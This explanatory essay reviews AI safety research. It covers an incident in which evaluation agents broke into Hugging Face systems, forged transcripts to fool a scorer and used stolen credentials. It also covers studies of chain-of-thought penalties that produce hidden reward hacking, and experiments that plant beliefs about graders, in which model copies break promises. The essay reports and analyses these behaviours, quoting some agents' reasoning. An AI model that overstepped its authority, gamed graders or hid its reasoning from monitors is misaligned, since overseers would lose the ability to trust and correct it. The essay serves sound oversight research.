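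The agents had also faced a gap between a conduct rule and a decision rule. Their instructions told them to use only the intended weakness and warned that any other method would fail, but the scorer applied a more lenient rule that they were never told about. In Dan-Cohen's thought experiment such a gap preserves deterrence, but here it seems to have made matters worse, because many agents could not obey the strict rule and still pass. Like Holmes's bad man, they considered what the scorer would catch, and because they overestimated this, they went to much greater lengths to deceive it.

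### What a hundred agents wanted

To find out why agents joined the attack, Wijk and colleagues studied the 100 that joined in the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. They had an AI model read these agents' transcripts and label every motive it found, so one agent could have several.

| Motive expressed in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code or direct access to it | 97 |
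| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software it was supposed to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model also assigned each agent a main motive, which was understanding the scorer for about 60% of agents and finding solutions or other agents' records for roughly 30%. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", and less by stealing answers.

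These percentages overstate the contrast with OpenAI's first account. If 97 agents wanted information about the scorer and 89 wanted solutions or records, at least 86 wanted both. The "solutions or records" label is also ambiguous, because a record of another agent's attempt might contain a solution to copy, but it might also show how the scorer had treated that attempt. Wijk and colleagues think many agents in the 30% may have wanted records for some purpose other than copying a solution, in which case fewer than 30% were mainly seeking answers. However, they had no time to check the labels carefully, and choosing one main motive for an agent that expressed four is a matter of judgment.

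Nearly all the agents in the attack were copies of one model and had been reading the same message board, so the table also does not provide 100 independent accounts. Some agents had no definite plan. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, and then coordinated much of the attack, reasoned only that old logs "could have novel exploration" and that it could "help broader ecosystem".

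In August OpenAI still called looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident, but accepted that beliefs about the scorer had prolonged it. Timing may explain part of the disagreement. On 9 July the agent that had started the message board became interested in Hugging Face because of one dataset, which contained another model's attempts at a similar test. The agents in the table joined two days later, when hundreds of others had already been working on ways to fool the scorer. A search for records and solutions could have become a search for the scorer by then.

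The agents' conduct, once investigators could see all of it, also supports the later explanation. Between the evening of 9 July and the start of the attack, most activity on the message board was aimed at making cheating look legitimate to the scorer. Some agents risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn how the scoring worked. One still had a very large budget when the others asked it to end its run for this purpose. It reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent that wanted only its own answer would have had no reason to agree. The agents also showed less interest in Hugging Face after the break-in produced nothing useful about the scorer, although many had stopped running by then.

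OpenAI also reviewed one of the training runs that had contributed to the research model. It found that agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code as the run went on, and that training had rewarded some of this behaviour. The courts' ban on arguing from a defendant's bad character has less force when a company is trying to repair a model and nearly all the suspects are copies of that model.

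Which motive came first matters for prevention. If the agents mainly wanted answers, OpenAI could remove most of the temptation by keeping answers out of reach, but if they mainly wanted to understand the scorer, they would still have had a reason to break in. Both motives probably arose from the difficulty of the tasks, because 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no model had solved.

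### Whether they knew it was out of bounds

A court would care less about the ranking of motives than about whether the agents knew that they had no permission.

Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack went beyond what they were authorized to do. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another accepted that attacking an outside company was "outside intended scope", but decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Wijk and colleagues found strong evidence that agents often understood they were doing something unintended, and found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of the test.

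The investigators checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this evidence, drawn at random from about 285 that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Even if they found no exceptions in 30 transcripts, roughly one agent in ten could still have believed that the attack was allowed, by the usual 95% standard. With 10 transcripts, about one in four could have.

The quoted statements also express different degrees of certainty. The agent that wrote about what the user "only authorizes" had something like knowledge. Another agent, also quoted by OpenAI, called the attack "potentially outside intended scope" and "arguably unauthorized", but went ahead for the sake of its goal. That is closer to recklessness under the *Model Penal Code*. The investigators checked only whether agents understood that the behaviour was unintended, so they would have put both agents in the same group,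 much as people who read the stories about John often grouped knowledge with recklessness.

Agents could overcome each other's doubts. One wrote that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent welcomed this as "authorization" and carried on. If it sincerely took the message as permission, it may no longer have known that it was acting without authorization. This argument would do little to help a human defendant, because the *Model Penal Code* protects people who rely on official advice about the law, and the advice here came from an accomplice.

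Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that noticed that another agent seemed to have uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face, recognised this as malicious activity and refused to take part at all. OpenAI quotes similar refusals, including one agent that called the break-in "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." Such refusals were rare, and of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% took part in the attack.

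The refusals are still valuable evidence about the other agents, which could read the same message board and so had enough information to recognise the attack as wrong. An investigator considering negligence can point to agents that did notice, rather than having to imagine what a reasonable agent would have noticed.

Other agents joined the attack but avoided particular methods. One decided not to use a key that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, though it went on using stolen credentials. On the message board, another suggested emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. A third vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get around security), and the agent that had suggested it obeyed. An agent that objects on these grounds has some idea that an effective method can still be forbidden.

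No agent reported the attack to a human. The investigators searched all the transcripts and found only three to six agents that had considered reporting what others were doing. Those agents apparently dropped the idea because they thought it was not their task or saw no easy way to do it.

### Forged actions and unedited reasoning

Agents tried to falsify their records because they thought the scorer would read them. At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed a clear interest in doing so. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria and included some other tampering with the scorer, were about 50%. Some agents made their transcripts show results that the recorded commands had not produced.

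Judging by their reasoning, the agents in the cases Wijk and colleagues saw forged records to convince the automated scorer that they had won their flags properly. A prosecutor might offer forged records as evidence of a guilty conscience, and someone who had only the agents' forgeries could reasonably suppose that they were hiding the break-in from OpenAI's staff. The investigators found only rare and fairly weak signs of attempts to deceive people. In one of the clearest cases, an agent gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-sounding description.

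The agents showed no comparable interest in altering their reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read their reasoning too. The investigators searched for agents planning to alter it and found none. One agent considering how to manipulate the evidence asked itself, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?"

Wijk and colleagues are not sure why the agents were so open in their reasoning. OpenAI tries to avoid training models on their chains of thought, and the investigators suggest that the agents may have been aware of this, or may have learned during training that they need not worry about scorers reading their reasoning. Alternatively, the agents may have got the idea from the ExploitGym paper or from general knowledge of how such scorers work. If training explains their openness, agents may become less open once a developer starts to penalise what they write.

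The search for altered reasoning would also have missed any agent that disguised its reasoning well, because the investigators looked for plans to do this in the reasoning itself, and such an agent would have left those plans out. The best evidence against widespread disguise is that the agents wrote freely about cheating, stolen credentials and fake results, any of which would have exposed them to a scorer that read their reasoning.

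The agents had tampered with the evidence of their actions, but their reasoning sometimes revealed this. For example, one agent arranged for a command to return a false result, then noted with excitement that it had worked.

Reading the reasoning earlier might have prevented the attack. OpenAI used programs to monitor chains of thought in much of its other work, but not in this test. It says its present system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate is hard to judge because OpenAI made it after learning what the attack looked like and using that knowledge to improve its searches for such behaviour.

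### How far to trust the findings

The forgeries affect the evidence itself, because at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contain false results. The forgeries that Wijk and colleagues found were all small tests and easy to spot, but their search missed some known cases, and they could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, stated that none of the attempts OpenAI had observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the false results in transcripts that OpenAI supplied, though the two groups may mean different things by a log being affected. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not address the difference.

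Missing data is a smaller problem than it was at first. On their first visit, at the end of July, the investigators worked with about 80 transcripts and then received about 200 more. They later traced a sample of messages to their senders and found that these transcripts covered only a minority of the activity behind the attack (roughly 30%, by OpenAI's estimate). For the third visit, in mid-August, OpenAI provided about 1,200 transcripts, which it had chosen by a simple search for agents that used the message board. Of 100 random messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that had sent them and another six to an agent but not to an action. They could not trace the last one. They estimate they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

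The extra data changed their conclusions. They learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully falsified transcripts, which their first search for deception had missed. They also agreed not to investigate how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the cases they point out. Their private version quoted more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed them to publish only thirty. They had to paraphrase the others, and marked places where they were unsure what an agent had meant. Paraphrasing makes the agents' states of mind harder to study, because a single word such as "potentially" can be the difference between recklessness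 and knowledge.

The investigators accepted no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. They also disclose that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

A more serious weakness is that the investigators could not read most of the evidence themselves. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which about 5% of the attacking agents had also run on. Sol wrote well over a thousand pages, which the investigators could only spot-check. It made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When it summarised the malicious change to Hugging Face's code, it did not make clear that the agent had been deceptive.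 The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

This weakness affects some findings more than others. If GPT-5.6 Sol was too lenient in judging the agents, it would have understated their misconduct, so the conclusion that they seldom tried to deceive people is the least secure. The conclusion that many knew the attack was out of bounds is safer, because a lenient reader would be more likely to miss such evidence than to invent it. The effect on the ranking of motives is harder to determine.

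Even a perfect reader could report only the reasons the agents wrote down, which may not be the reasons they acted. Researchers could test this by giving the same model the same impossible tasks, telling it that the scorer checks only the flag, and seeing whether it still tries to break into Hugging Face. Nobody can rerun a defendant's crime in this way. Wijk and colleagues could not run the experiment on the research model either, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack.

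## Penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning

The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not disguise their reasoning, perhaps because OpenAI tries to keep its graders from scoring it. In one training run at Google, a grader accidentally scored a model's reasoning. Google later measured the effect and published the results in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), released with a new model in October.

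The penalty in that run was meant for reward hacking, which is getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. For example, an agent might delete a test that its program fails. The grader could also see the model's chain of thought, so the penalty applied to what the model wrote there as well as to what it did. The run was small and "not part of any production model", so the figures don't describe Argon itself.

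### What the percentages measure

Cheng (2026) quotes the main findings in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a set of short posts on the forum LessWrong. During training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent, while features of the model's solutions that tend to accompany hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that were silent, meaning that the model did not mention them in its reasoning, rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

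The 61% is a fall in the use of certain words, not in openly discussed hacks. The other two figures are shares of all hacks, not of all attempts, so on their own they can't show whether the model hacked more or less often. If hacks increased by as much as the features that accompany them, the 26% allows a rough estimate. The table starts from an invented total of 1,000 hacks.

| | Start of training | End, if hacks rose by 26% | End, if hacks stayed level |
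|---|---|---|---|
| Silent hacks | 112 | 459 | 364 |
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 | 636 |
| All hacks | 1,000 | 1,260 | 1,000 |

On the first assumption, silent hacks roughly quadrupled, while openly mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. This estimate is rough because some honest solutions may share the features that Google counted. But silent hacks must have increased unless the total number of hacks fell by more than 69%, which would be very hard to reconcile with a rise in the features of hacking.

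Use of the words also fell much faster than the number of openly mentioned hacks in either column. Perhaps the model wrote about its hacks more briefly, or in terms that Google's count missed. Someone who tracked only these words would have thought that hacking had fallen by more than half when it was probably rising.

In a comparable run, Google excluded the reasoning from the penalty, and talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in hacking-related words, but not that it caused the extra hacking, since models can learn to hack more during reinforcement learning without the penalty.

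### Why the words can change before the conduct

Training favours leaving hacks out of the reasoning whenever unmentioned hacks score better than admitted ones. This happens even if the model doesn't know about the penalty or plan to evade it.

Suppose a programming task is worth 10 points and honest attempts succeed 30% of the time, averaging 3 points. A hack always passes the tests but scores nothing if the grader catches it. A grader that reads the model's reasoning catches 90% of the hacks disclosed there and 40% of the undisclosed ones. Disclosed hacks therefore average 1 point and undisclosed hacks average 6, so training will favour undisclosed hacks over both disclosed hacks and honest work.

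If the grader cannot see the reasoning, it catches 40% of hacks whether or not the model admits them, so admitted and unadmitted hacks now both average 6 points. The model still learns to hack, but it no longer scores higher by keeping the hack out of its reasoning, and a developer who reads the reasoning can discover the problem. Honest work would score higher than hacking only if the grader caught more than 70% of hacks from the model's conduct alone.

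Training can only reinforce behaviour that the model sometimes produces. In Google's run, about one hack in nine was silent from the beginning, so training had plenty of silent hacks to reinforce. The penalty is more likely to change conduct when a hack is so complicated that the model has to work it out in writing, because the model can't then carry out the hack without writing down its reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT is short for chain of thought) makes a similar distinction, suggesting that such training mostly changes what a model tends to write when it doesn't need to write its reasoning down, and does less to improve its ability to reason unseen.

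### Doing it on purpose

OpenAI researchers had already produced the same effect deliberately. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) studied a reasoning model being trained to write programs that pass tests. The model found two hacks that worked on many tasks, both of which avoided running the tests properly. The researchers asked GPT-4o, a weaker model, to look for these hacks. It caught 60% of them when it saw only the model's actions and 95% when it could also read the reasoning.

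The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the training score. At first, the penalised model hacked less and solved more tasks properly than one trained without the penalty. With more training, however, it went back to hacking at a significant rate and left its intentions out of its reasoning, so the monitor no longer found them.

The method's early success makes it both tempting and hard to use safely. When the monitor raises fewer alarms, a developer can't easily tell whether the model has stopped hacking or only stopped mentioning it. Baker and colleagues could tell the difference because they had other ways to identify the hacks. Developers are least likely to have such alternatives for the misconduct they most need the reasoning to reveal.

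### Accidents in larger models

Google is one of three leading developers that have mistakenly exposed models' reasoning to a training score. According to Redwood Research, a technical error at Anthropic exposed the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of episodes for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training.

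Redwood Research thought that Anthropic could probably have found the larger error by inspecting 100 random examples of what its graders received. If 8% of the examples were faulty, a check of that size would miss all of them about once in 4,000 tries. The same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding the smaller error. A more sensitive test is to change only the reasoning in many records and see whether the scores change.

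OpenAI also found that some of its graders had seen reasoning, and it investigated whether this had done any damage. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines OpenAI's evidence (RL stands for reinforcement learning). For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the scores, and OpenAI's general measure of how well a monitor can read the model stayed fairly constant.

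These results are compatible with Google's. If a grader gives nearly the same score whether or not it reads the reasoning, hacks disclosed in the reasoning score about the same as undisclosed ones, so training puts little pressure on the model to change what it writes there. Google's penalty, however, targeted hacking, which the reasoning often revealed.

Redwood Research judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about OpenAI's affected models. It also described damage that the measurements could have missed. If the model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the attempts that the faulty grader scored, and the grader marked down only those, the penalty would affect 15 in every million attempts overall. In a very large training run, that might still be enough to stop the model mentioning such goals, while OpenAI's general measure would hardly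 change.

Redwood Research estimated that there was perhaps a 3% chance that the accident had suppressed this or something similarly worrying. Even if it had, a monitor would probably notice the model planning a particular harmful act, but OpenAI would have lost early evidence of the model's inclinations. Similarly, if a man stopped writing threats in his diary, police might still catch him in the act, but they would have lost an early sign of what he was inclined to do.

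### Reading without training

Given these results, developers may use a monitor to read a model's reasoning, but they should not use the monitor's verdict to train the model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives Google's accident as an example of why the company doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI has a similar policy for its reasoning models.

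The monitor can still act on a verdict by blocking an action or alerting staff, and engineers who learn of a hack can repair the test that allowed it. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for monitoring the company's internal traffic. Programs that read activations run first, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation. People then respond to what these find.

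Some uses are harder to classify. A developer might train ten models and release the one whose reasoning contains the fewest signs of hacking. The developer hasn't penalised any reasoning during training, but may have picked the model that hides its hacks best. Redwood Research warns that selecting against observed hacking can favour the kinds that are likely to go undetected. Choosing once among ten models applies far less pressure than scoring millions of attempts, though repeating the choice with every new model would increase that pressure.

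### Two ways to keep a test from shaping behaviour

This policy resembles Dan-Cohen's acoustic separation, because in both cases the test works worse if it shapes the behaviour of those it judges.

The training policy differs from acoustic separation, which hides a rule from people, in that it withholds a training signal from a model. A developer could tell a model how the monitor works and still comply with the policy, as long as the monitor's verdict never affected the model's score. Secrecy alone would achieve little, because a model can adapt to a penalty that nobody has described to it. Dan-Cohen saw that people can infer a hidden rule from outcomes, and the training policy keeps the outcomes from the model.

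It also avoids the main moral objection to acoustic separation, raised by Singer and Plaxton, that officials would be misleading citizens in order to control them. Developers can publish this policy without misleading anyone. Lawyer-client privilege is a closer legal parallel. It encourages clients to speak candidly by generally keeping what they tell their lawyers out of court, and it works best when everyone knows about it.

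Singer's practical objection, that the separation will leak, applies to AI too. At the three AI companies, the leaks were software errors.

Finally, Dan-Cohen's sealed rooms preserve deterrence, whereas the training policy gives up one means of improving behaviour in order to preserve evidence.

### Pressure from other directions

Training can still put pressure on a model's reasoning even when the monitor's verdict is kept out of it. Graders score the model's answers, and a model that learns to leave embarrassing admissions out of its answers may start leaving them out of its reasoning too. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models express much less of their reasoning in the chain of thought than OpenAI's do, largely because of how they were trained, but he doesn't think the accidents are the main cause. He points out that these models don't distinguish sharply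 between the spaces for reasoning and answers, and sometimes do their thinking in the answer.

Ordinary training techniques unrelated to monitoring may also make a model's reasoning less candid. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, told models about weaknesses in a programming environment and asked them not to exploit them. During reinforcement learning, the models learned to exploit them anyway. One run included a KL penalty, which is commonly used to discourage a model from drifting far from how it wrote before this training. In that run, the model's reasoning about its hacks became unfaithful, while in the run without the penalty it stayed faithful. Perhaps the original model would seldom have announced that it was about to disobey, so the penalty discouraged such announcements. A comparison of two runs is weak evidence for this explanation.

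Developers also train new models on text that older models produced, so a habit of leaving things out could pass from one model to the next. Redwood Research concluded that company staff and outside campaigners should not focus too much on banning direct training on reasoning, since the ban may not be enough. This is a good reason to measure how readable the reasoning remains, whatever causes it to decline, but a weaker reason to relax the ban, because Google's comparison indicates that direct pressure does harm of its own.

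A model could also learn about monitoring from papers that developers publish on their monitors, since later models may train on those papers. For this knowledge to matter, a model must be able to control what it writes while it reasons. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that current models struggle to do so. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, the same study found that telling models about the monitoring raised their measured control by at most four percentage points.

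That reassurance may not last. The March study found that one form of reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can check, reduced this control to less than a tenth of its earlier level. But in November, Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this control. They also found that models better at predicting text can do more reasoning without a chain of thought, and they expect monitoring to become harder as models improve. Cheng adds that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling its reasoning, which nobody knew when it came out because the relevant test did not yet exist.

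### The cost of leaving misconduct alone

If a monitor finds a model planning to cheat and the developer does not correct the model, training may keep rewarding the cheating. In the invented example, a grader that can't see the reasoning still gives hacks an average of 6 points, twice as much as honest work. Baker and colleagues called the disadvantage of leaving reasoning unpenalised a "monitorability tax". Repairing tests and graders reduces this disadvantage, but only for hacks that somebody knows how to prevent or to detect from the model's conduct.

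Another option is to train against evidence from a model's internal activations. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) tested monitors that read these activations and compared two ways of using the monitors in training. In the one where an alarm lowered an attempt's score, hacking stayed low in all three runs for each of two monitors. Both monitors still flagged nearly all of a fixed set of 278 hacking responses, with few false alarms.

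The other method adjusted the model directly to reduce the monitor's reading. By the end of training, the monitors flagged none of the same responses, even though the text was unchanged and still contained the hacks. This is probably because direct adjustment can use the monitor's own calculations to find the smallest change that stops it flagging a hack, while a score only makes some of the model's own attempts more likely.

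This result weakens the case for banning all training with monitors, at least for monitors that read activations. It doesn't justify penalising written reasoning, because Baker and colleagues also used the monitor's output only to change the score, and their model still learned to hide its intentions.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose training a model's reasoning without using a monitor's verdict. Their method rewards a chain of thought for its mutual information with the model's output, which is how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. If the output is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, the mutual information is one bit when the reasoning always reveals which, and zero when the reasoning would look the same in both cases. The method therefore rewards an admission that helps to predict the output, whereas a monitor's penalty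 would punish it.

The method was tested on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. One had learned to compress its reasoning, another had learned to evade a monitor, and the third had been trained on artificially written documents. All three became easier to monitor. The method may be better at revealing what a model will do than why. If a model writes "delete the failing test" in its chain of thought, an investigator can predict the deletion but still not know whether the model meant to cheat or thought the test was obsolete.

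## Whether a model follows its instructions or its grader

A model that behaves well may be following its instructions, or it may be doing whatever it expects its grader to reward. Its conduct looks the same either way as long as the grader rewards what the instructions ask for. In 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research separated the two motives by giving copies of a model false beliefs about what its grader would reward.

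### Instructions for the model and for its judges

OpenAI publishes a *Model Spec* that sets out how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI (2025) described all of it, except an overview meant mainly for human readers, as "direct instructions to the model". Nobody can override the "root" rules. Below those, OpenAI's other instructions outrank those of developers who build on the model, and developers' instructions outrank the user's.

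In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organised around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to the old one in practice, still consisting more of rules for action than descriptions of good character. One root rule he quotes requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a test.

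In Dan-Cohen's terms, the Spec is mainly a conduct rule, though it also contains some promises about how OpenAI itself will behave. A grader's scoring guide is a decision rule, and so is a monitor's threshold for blocking an action. The Spec can serve as both kinds of rule if a developer gives it to a grader to score the model's compliance.

A model's instructions and the rule its grader applies can easily diverge. A grader that only runs a program's tests gives full marks to a model that breaks an instruction to pass them. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its released models "do not yet fully reflect" its Model Spec, so readers cannot tell from the Spec alone which rule a model has learned to follow.

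### Planting a belief about the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. Such a model resembles Holmes's bad man, who cares about the law only to predict what the courts will do to him.

The simplest test would be to state in the prompt what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the researchers' shorter account, describes a user asking a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number. A stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. But capable models often treat information in a prompt as suspect. GPT-5.5 treated a similar conflict as a test and followed the user's instruction, which may also have been an attempt to satisfy a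 grader.

The researchers therefore trained the belief into the model. They used a language model to write about 4,600 fictional documents for each belief, including memos, news articles and training manuals, and trained copies of o3 on them. The documents described what each party wanted but never showed a model acting on that information, because the copies might then have simply imitated the behavior.

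Most of the beliefs were about questions of programming style with no right answer, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. The other two choices were between two ways of building a list and between code that recovers from errors and code that stops.

In early trials, the documents gave only one party's preference, which made the results misleading. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European Union law required a certain style. It reasoned that the leadership would want to comply, and adopted the style. A model that adopts the grader's style might likewise be assuming that users want it.

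The final design set two parties against each other. One copy learned that the grader wanted double quotation marks and users wanted single ones, while a second copy learned the reverse. The measure was the difference between them:

*grader gap = rate of double quotation marks when the grader wants them and users don't − rate when users want them and the grader doesn't*

If the rates are 80% and 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap is about zero for a model that ignores both parties and negative for one that sides with users. For most of the o3 results, the researchers compared odds instead of percentages, because a rate already near 0% or 100% can't move much closer to that limit.

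They also tested OpenAI's leadership, representing the developer, and a fictional EU regulation, which served as a control because a model has little reason to take it into account when writing code. With three styles, six pairs of parties and two directions, they needed 36 copies of each version of o3. They used four versions, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run meant to improve the model's abilities, which included no safety training.

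### Later versions sided more with the grader

On average across 14 sets of programming tasks, the grader's advantage over each of the other parties grew during training. The gaps among users, leadership and EU law changed much less, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to all authority. The grader's advantage clearly grew on short Python problems, but results were mixed on some other sets, including one of longer programming exercises.

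Højmark and colleagues then tested a moral choice. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could not finish its task without it. Some copies of the model had learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. Others had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task finished and leadership wanted honesty | Broke it when the grader wanted honesty and leadership wanted the task finished |
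|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Changing what the model believed its grader wanted multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about two in the early version and by nearly 70 in the late one. The documents did not teach the late version to lie, because it had broken the promise about as often before reading them. They made it more honest when it thought the grader wanted it to keep its word, which it then did 91% of the time, even though it had also learned that its developer's leadership did not want that. Someone who saw only those runs would have thought it trustworthy. The same pattern appeared in a second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports to a regulator.

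Some copies wrote out their reasons. One recalled that leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure, worked out that keeping its promise would make the grader's tests fail, and then made the promise and broke it. In separate tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%, so their written reasoning sometimes left out the grader even when they acted on it.

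The contrast between copies does not depend on such admissions. It shows whether the model would have acted differently had it believed something else.

The researchers also checked their method on versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, which they had trained to please the grader, users or leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, however, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to incomplete training, since the original model already favoured the grader, but the method may also overstate the grader's influence. Any such bias would matter less when comparing early and late versions of o3, because that comparison used the same documents for both.

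A further check used two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tests. On one style choice, the grader gap averaged 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. The gap for Kimi K2.5 rose only from 2 to 15, which fitted Redwood's impression that Kimi K2.5 had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

### What safety training might have changed

Developers normally add safety training before they release a model, so these results do not show that the released version of o3 would follow its grader rather than its instructions. Safety training might have made the model care more about what its developers wanted, or taught it what graders reward in situations that look like safety tests. Its scores would improve in both cases.

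Repeating the experiment before and after safety training would help to tell these apart. Højmark and colleagues suspect that safety training will work less well on reward-seeking models. They cite earlier work in which safety training carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders. That is a reason for concern, but they did not test whether reward-seeking has this effect.

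The finding also comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. The researchers set the grader against parties such as executives, but not against the *Model Spec*. A model might give more weight to a written rule it has trained on than to the reported wishes of executives, so the experiment is only an indirect test of whether the Spec guides behaviour.

### A verdict that changes the actor

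The comparison with law fails once a grader has given its score. A conviction gives a thief and anyone who hears of it a reason not to steal, but they can ignore that reason. In reinforcement learning, the score changes the model itself, whether or not the model knows about the score or wants a good one. If courts worked this way, wrongly acquitting a thief would make him more inclined to steal.

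A scoring guide used in training is therefore a decision rule that directly shapes the model's conduct, even if developers never show it to the model. A monitor that blocks a released model's actions is more like a court, as long as developers don't use its verdicts in training.

The difference from people is not absolute. Prison can change someone's character, and a model can sometimes think ahead about training much as a person thinks about punishment. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes a model that occasionally reasoned, without prompting, that a bad action now might be reinforced and make similar ones more likely later. It seemed to be protecting goals its developers would approve of. A model with worse goals could use the same reasoning to behave well in training and so keep those goals.

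### Why variety may favour reward-seeking

The usual fix for a model that has learned the wrong goal is more varied training. In a well-known example, a game-playing program was trained to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin around would expose the mistake, because running right would no longer score well. It is much harder to design a task that gives a low score to a model seeking a high one, at least if the model correctly guesses what the grader rewards.

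More varied training might even make the problem worse. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking.

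Suppose, for example, that a developer can run a million attempts. If they are spread evenly over ten kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind has 100,000 chances to be rewarded. If they are spread over a thousand kinds, it has only 1,000. A habit of working out what the grader scores highly could be rewarded in all million attempts either way, so more variety makes narrow tricks less able to compete with it.

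Following instructions is also a general strategy, and it would do as well as reward-seeking if every grader rewarded it. Reward-seeking has the advantage where a grader rewards something other than following the instructions, so the effect of adding tasks depends partly on how many of them have faulty graders.

In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at the start, as long as training is diverse enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting frequency requires diversity to grow by roughly the same factor. The o3 results fit these predictions only loosely, because they show reward-seeking increasing over a training run but don't compare diverse training with narrow training.

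### Matching the grader to the instructions, or hiding the test

One response is to make graders reward what the specification asks for. Even a reward-seeking model would then gain nothing by breaking its instructions. Another is inoculation prompting, which changes the training instructions to permit the shortcut that a faulty grader rewards. This resembles legalising an act that courts never punish. Højmark and colleagues note that inoculation prompting helps only partly and can still have unwanted effects in new situations.

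When the grader rewards the conduct the instructions call for, a model behaves better, but its behavior doesn't reveal whether it is following the instructions or seeking the grader's approval. A model that has only sought approval may behave differently when nobody is grading it or when it can fool the grader. The Spec is also meant to cover situations nobody foresaw, and no developer can build a reliable grader for all of those in advance.

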